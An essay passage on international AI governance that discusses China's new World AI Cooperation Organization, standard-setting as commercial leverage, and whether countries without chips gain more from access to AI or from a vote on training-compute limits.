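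The first 29 countries joined China's World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July, and Fudan University (2026) reports that seven more, including Vietnam, Tanzania and Iran, signed on 31 July. *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that the organization is outside the United Nations system and that its founding members include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia. Xi Jinping also promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. If 100 countries shared them equally, each could send ten people a year. Within a few years, that could provide the staff for a chip registry, though it wouldn't build an AI industry.

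China would gain from this too. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that setting technical standards helps a country's companies sell abroad and makes it harder for their competitors, and that the United States should take part in international AI bodies for this reason. Both countries therefore have a commercial interest in deciding how others measure and test AI, apart from any interest in safety.

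A country can have access to AI products without having a say in the metric. Suppose Importer becomes a trusted partner and its hospitals use Leader's best model. If the parties then lower the training cap below 10^24 FLOP, the hospitals can keep using that model, but Importer's own model becomes illegal, and its government has no vote on the change. Leader also decides who counts as trusted and can reverse that decision.

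For a country with few chips, access may still be worth more than a vote, at least at first. Access can help treat patients, and most governments aren't planning a training run that any proposed ban would stop. But a state can use a vote to defend its access, and without one it has little to bargain with when the terms get worse.

Plan A would give most countries access, data centers and a share of the wealth. Alexander calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and says including them isn't strictly necessary because no other country can do much with AI. The MIRI draft likewise offers other members infrastructure but no initial seat on its council.

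At the Shanghai conference, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The new organization gives its members a seat, but no international AI limit exists for them to vote on. If negotiations over one began, members could use the organization to bargain together. However, it is based in Shanghai, and China is one of the two states most likely to write the limit.
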